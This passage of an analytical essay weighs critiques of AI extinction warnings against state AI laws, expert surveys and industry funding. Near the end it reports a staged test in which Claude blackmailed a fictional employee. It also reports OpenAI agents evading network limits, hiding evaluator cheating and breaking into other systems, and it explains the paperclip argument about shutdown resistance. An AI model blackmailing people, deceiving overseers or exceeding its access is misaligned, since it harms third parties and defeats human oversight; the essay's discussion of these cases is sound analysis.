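The states went further than Congress. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that early design choices in regulation can have lasting effects. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It doesn't require anyone to get the state's permission to release a model. Its main obligations apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks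 and follow it. A smaller company that passes the compute threshold has lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and a typical startup has none.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same revenue limit in its final form. Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois were considering similar bills, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The revenue limit resembles a Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, as the law already does with banks and insurers, rather than to regulate particular models or uses.

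Revenue limits protect startups better than compute thresholds do, but SB 53 depends on both. The law requires a public report on each new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that trained a very capable model with less computing power would not have to publish a report. Legislators could lower the threshold to cover such models, but without the revenue limit, the law would then also cover many small developers.

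Much of the industry has tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* recounts that in the first half of 2025 industry advocates sought a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and offered no federal rules in exchange. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. That August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

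The industry complains that companies can't keep up with dozens of different state laws. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) answers that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have managed it. Their experience shows that companies can comply, but it doesn't show that complying costs small companies the same share of their income as large ones.

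Masnick's prediction about licensing remains untested because no licensing law exists, but this evidence does count against his account of what large companies want. Most of them fought the specific rules proposed, even rules that exempted smaller competitors and so gave the large companies no protection from them. Masnick could reply that these companies support regulation in general but oppose specific rules. That may well be true of OpenAI, but if so, the company was not counting on compliance costs to keep rivals out.

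### Whom a pause would have bound

The pause letter did not ask for licences. The Future of Life Institute told critics that a pause would affect "a very small pool of actors", because it concerned only the most advanced training runs by the largest developers. OpenAI and its closest rivals would have had to stop, while a startup with a weaker model could have carried on. The pause would have protected OpenAI from being overtaken for six months, but it would also have prevented the company from extending its lead.

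The Future of Life Institute did later call for licensing. Its recommendations on the Senate's AI roadmap include "licensure", with auditors who could prohibit a release. So Masnick was right that people who warned of extinction would ask for licences, though the institute again wanted them only for the most advanced general-purpose systems.

Even a rule that does protect large companies may reduce the risk. The Center for AI Safety compared AI licensing to drug approval, which requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe before they sell it. Approval is expensive and probably helps big pharmaceutical companies, but that alone is not a good reason to abolish it. A critic would have to show that the extra safety is worth less than the lost competition, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who agrees with Masnick that the stories are "fanciful" will see little extra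 safety to weigh against the lost competition.

*Taxi Driver*, an essay on the 2026 version of this dispute, says one camp believes AI is "too dangerous to distribute" and the other believes it is "too dangerous to centralize". It points out that the United States treats firearms as both.

Weiss-Blatt would rely more on existing law. In April 2026 she argued that consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust and other laws already apply to AI. Using them avoids a new licence fee for small developers. But many of these laws punish or compensate for harm after it has happened, which is a reasonable way to deal with a biased lending program but would not help against extinction.

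### The charge against Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 critics made this argument against Anthropic. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American systems at a much lower price. It was open-weight, meaning its developer had published the trained parameters so anyone could run or change it. The Trump administration considered restrictions, and Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it after some hesitation, but Anthropic did not.

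Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He conceded that a ban would protect American companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, including Anthropic's. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

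Techdirt (2026) responded on 29 July that the crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety", since a test would find a dangerous capability however the model had acquired it. But Amodei wanted the crackdown because, he argued, distillation allowed companies backed by an authoritarian state to come within a few months of the American frontier despite having fewer chips. A safety test does not address that concern, so Techdirt's objection misses part of his case, though the crackdown would also hurt Anthropic's cheaper competitors.

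The Techdirt article called safety testing "obviously important" but warned that a legal requirement could become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could afford. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called a proposal for mandatory outside audits "a textbook regulatory moat" and did not grant that such audits were important.

Anthropic's opponents also had money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips and benefits from every additional model that runs on them. According to reporting quoted in Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that tighter restrictions would secure Anthropic and OpenAI's lead. These executives evidently agreed with Masnick that such rules can protect leading companies, and they had a commercial reason to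 resist them.

By August 2026, the leading companies had little lasting advantage over competitors. That month, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) described the best models as "basically commodities", with free alternatives only a few months behind. Sernau had predicted something close to this in 2023. Having so little advantage gives the leading companies more reason to want rules that protect them.

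Masnick probably wrote the July 2026 article himself, since it refers to a colleague called Karl and to the author's earlier writing about the open web. If so, his view has changed little in three years. In 2023 he accepted that AI might need some rules, and the 2026 article says there are "legitimate reasons" for mandatory testing but that it "can also create its own moat". The main difference is that he now has a specific proposal to criticise and can separate the parts he considers protectionist from those he might accept.

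## The argument that the warnings lack evidence and serve those who issue them

Masnick and Weiss-Blatt both claimed that nobody had real evidence for the extinction warnings and suggested that the people issuing them stood to gain. These claims are independent, because whether someone gains from a warning doesn't determine whether the danger is real.

In her 14 April 2023 Techdirt article, "The AI Doomers' Playbook", Weiss-Blatt combined the two claims in her definition of a "doomer", which required a person to meet every criterion on her list.

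| Criterion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Makes up fake scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity | Evidence |
| Offers no evidence for them | Evidence |
| Has watched or read too much science fiction | Origin of the belief |
| Says AI's godlike power means it should be stopped | Policy |
| Believes that only he and a chosen few can stop it | Motive |
| Wants frightened people to support his work with money | Motive |
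| Ignores trade-offs (Adam Thierer's addition) | Policy |

Only two of the seven criteria concern evidence, and the first assumes the answer by calling the scenarios fake. Proving that someone earns a living from warnings would satisfy a different criterion, not either of those two.

Her complaint that the pause letter ignored trade-offs is fair, since the letter does not estimate what would be lost in a six-month pause. She also wrote that it offered only rhetorical questions and no evidence of an unprecedented existential risk. The letter did cite research, but one of the papers was "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors rejected how the letter used it. However, a short open letter is unlikely to make the best case for existential risk, and her article does not discuss the longer arguments of Nick Bostrom or Stuart Russell.

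### The paperclip objection

Masnick wrote in Techdirt that the scenarios seemed "static" and all went back to Bostrom's story about paperclips, which he considered irrelevant to the real world.

In the thought experiment, someone gives an extremely capable machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine resists being switched off, because it could then make no more paperclips, and it takes over more and more of the world's resources to make them. It has no hostility toward people, but it eventually uses the matter they are made of, because nothing in its goal requires it to leave them alone.

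The paperclip story illustrates a more general argument that Russell made. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, a program designed only to minimise delivery times could require drivers to travel at unsafe speeds. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

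The research project AI Impacts put this argument to machine-learning researchers in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Of the respondents, 82% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and 58% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But 40% considered work on it less valuable than work on other AI problems, while 27% considered it more valuable.

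Masnick was therefore right that many of the scenarios have a common root, but he can't refute them just by dismissing the paperclip story. He would have to argue that designers won't leave out anything important, that systems won't become capable enough for the omission to matter, or that people will notice and correct it in time. A reader complained in the comments that Masnick had never explained why "doomers" expected doom. Some scenarios are also unrelated to paperclips, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI system to design a biological weapon.

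Readers of Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article argued about what would count as evidence. One wrote that "doomers" had only hypothetical scenarios and no evidence that these were likely. Another replied that the feared systems didn't exist yet, so people could only reason from analogies, history and logic. Both had a point, and the lack of direct evidence helps explain why people who wanted evidence turned to surveys of experts.

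### What "half of researchers" meant

In *The AI Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin mentioned the 2022 AI Impacts survey three times. They said half of more than 700 researchers had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Weiss-Blatt called this false, and it did misdescribe the survey.

AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 authors from two leading conferences and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. It put each of its two extinction questions to a random subset of respondents. By Weiss-Blatt's count, 149 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another 162 estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. She cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had found that only 81 people answered 10% or more.

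The "half" evidently comes from the control question, since its median answer was 10% and 81 is exactly half of the 162 people who answered it. Harris and Raskin had applied it to more than 700 people. The median answer to the other question was 5%.

Weiss-Blatt treats the small number as a serious defect, but a random subset can represent a larger group quite well. The usual margin of error for a share of one half among 162 people is

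1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points either way. The 83% who never responded are a bigger problem. If none of them would have answered 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would fall to about 9%. If all of them would have, it would rise to about 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is far wider than anything the small subset could cause.

Weiss-Blatt also leaves out a broader question that did not depend on these subsets. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". 48% of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%, while 25% gave it zero. Harris and Raskin would have been roughly right if they had said that about half the respondents saw at least a 10%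 chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median was again 5%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that this is the middle researcher's estimate, not the share of researchers who expect disaster.

The answers are also inconsistent. The median probability was higher for extinction through loss of control of AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way, though the first is one case of the second and can't be more probable. AI Impacts suggested that this was chance, or that people find a more specific story easier to believe. Chance is a poor explanation, because the same pattern appeared the next year among many more respondents. The numbers are rough impressions that evidently change with the wording of the question.

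### Later surveys

The follow-up took place in October 2023 and had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Their paper, which also covers the 2022 survey, came out in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Weiss-Blatt had written that it was "not a coincidence" that no such journal had published the 2022 survey, a criticism that is now out of date. She had also objected that the extinction questions set no time limit. A version limited to the next hundred years also produced a median of 5%.

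Her most personal criticism was that believers in AI risk had run and paid for the survey, which she compared to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety. Katja Grace, who led it, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else, so worried enthusiasts can't have produced the headline figure. But an estimate from someone who has barely considered a subject is weak evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

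Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to take part, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that respondents may be more junior. Grace concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and that many respondents may not have meant literal extinction. She also cites an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, but she doubts that the effect is general because she knows of only one such result.

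Who is asked matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but a "catastrophe" could be a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development, though people can hold that policy view for many reasons.

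Weiss-Blatt was right that Harris and Raskin had misreported the survey. But the larger survey found opinion similarly divided, and the claim that only a fringe of the field is concerned is no longer credible. Grace claims little more than this for her results and says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

### Who pays for the warnings

Weiss-Blatt wrote in April 2023 that the Musk Foundation had contributed €3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's €4 million budget for 2021, or 87.5%. By December she was describing Elon Musk as the source of "nearly 90% of FLI's funds", without giving a year. Her review of 2024 reported that the institute had converted a gift of cryptocurrency into $665 million with the help of the exchange FTX and its sister company, Alameda Research.

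These figures are hard to reconcile. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the conversion must have happened more than a year before she called Musk the source of nearly all the institute's money. The Musk donations she lists, $10 million in 2015 and the 3.5 million euros, come to about 2% of the cryptocurrency gift. The 87.5% may be correct for one year's budget, but it is a poor measure of who finances the institute. The gift also accounts for more than 40% of the $1.6 billion that she says the effective altruism movement has put into work on existential risk.

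She reported that the Center for AI Safety received over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism. She also found that the Future of Life Institute gave Harris's Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. This grant is relevant to viewers of a film that presents Harris as a moderate.

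Funders can influence which researchers have jobs, which questions they study and which results receive publicity. That is a good reason to check the research itself more carefully. Grace's separate look at the unconcerned respondents is better evidence about bias in the survey than a list of her donors. The same standard applies to Weiss-Blatt, who quotes Yann LeCun and Spencer Ante in support of her case. Both worked for Meta, which has a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions on AI, but they could still be right.

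### Fear as marketing, and sincere fear

Masnick compared the warnings to ghost stories in which the storyteller is "selling the solution". Weiss-Blatt described a different sales technique, in which Sam Altman tells people that his technology could end the world, and investors and potential employees conclude that it must be very powerful.

Her own evidence weakens this as an account of Altman's motives. She quotes him saying in 2016 that his friends talked about an attack by AI, and that he kept guns, gold and gas masks for emergencies. He seems to have had this fear, or at least talked about it, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though it may have become useful to the company later.

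Weiss-Blatt used the phrase "Panic-as-a-Business" for non-profits, but it doesn't fit the activists in her December 2025 Techdirt article, *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. They belonged to Stop AI, a small volunteer group that blockaded OpenAI's offices, and she acknowledges that it lacked the wider movement's funding. One of its founders had lived in a homeless shelter for four months. In November 2025, according to the group, he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

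She argues in this article that talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people. The worry is reasonable, and it depends on the activists being sincere. But one case can't establish how often this happens, and a belief with terrible consequences can still be true. The group's website provides better evidence against its warnings. The group originally warned there of doom from any model trained with more than 10²³ operations, a level that many models have since passed by a factor of a hundred.

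The marketing theory returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios reported that many people saw this as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

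Coxon's warning would be odd marketing, since a company about to sell shares does not usually want a senior employee to announce that it can't make its future product safe. He had also given up a well-paid job. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two more Anthropic safety researchers supported his account. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Some of these people may have mixed motives, but it is hard to believe that they are all pretending.

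The political communication scholar David Karpf accepted that the warnings were sincere but did not find them persuasive. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, argued that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, which he likened to Scientology, and that its members had talked one another into extreme conclusions. If he is right, agreement among ten such colleagues is little stronger evidence than the opinion of one. But neither the origin of a belief nor its funding can refute it, and Karpf's explanation doesn't cover the surveyed researchers who had hardly thought about the subject. He added that the warnings create marketing hype regardless of intent. On that view, Weiss-Blatt could be right about the effect of the warnings even if the motive was different.

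The size of the audience doesn't prove anything either. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones.

### Staged tests and a real break-in

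In April 2026 Weiss-Blatt accused the documentary *The AI Doc* of false balance, a charge that is valid only if the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. Given how divided researchers are, she would need to show that first, and pointing out that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote Harry Potter fan fiction doesn't show it. Her fact-checking is stronger. For example, she notes that a book by Karen Hao, an industry critic interviewed in the film, gave a figure for water use that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

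Weiss-Blatt also objected to how the film treats an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee. The director asks whether anyone had taught it to do that, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research answers that "it learned to do that on its own". According to Weiss-Blatt, Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts until blackmail became the default result.

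Viewers should have been told how much work it took to produce this result, because a result that hard to produce doesn't show how often a model would behave that way in an office. But putting a model in a situation where blackmail is tempting is different from teaching it to blackmail, and a staged test can still show what a model is capable of.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts later events at OpenAI that were not staged in this way. Between May and July 2026, during internal training and cybersecurity evaluations, the company's agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also tried to conceal that they had cheated an evaluator, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

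This is better evidence than the blackmail experiment because OpenAI was not trying to produce the behaviour, although agents in a hacking test are more likely than most to hack something. It also gives Russell's argument some of the real-world relevance that Masnick thought the paperclip story lacked. The agents disregarded another company's security, which is what Russell would expect of a system whose objective did not include it.

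This is still a long way from extinction, which would require systems that people could not stop, pursuing something that would kill everyone. People did stop these agents. *Who Can Say No?* endorses an expert panel's conclusion that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems. That is true, but the incident doesn't show that people will lose control of them either. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, it eventually found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one in 35,000, which is rare for a single run but less reassuring for a company that runs huge numbers of agents.

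The largest gap in the evidence concerns AI systems that design better successors, which then do the same. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers this plausible given AI's current abilities but argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If so, Weiss-Blatt has good reason to distrust estimates such as Hubinger's 10%, but no firmer basis for calling the threat "imaginary".
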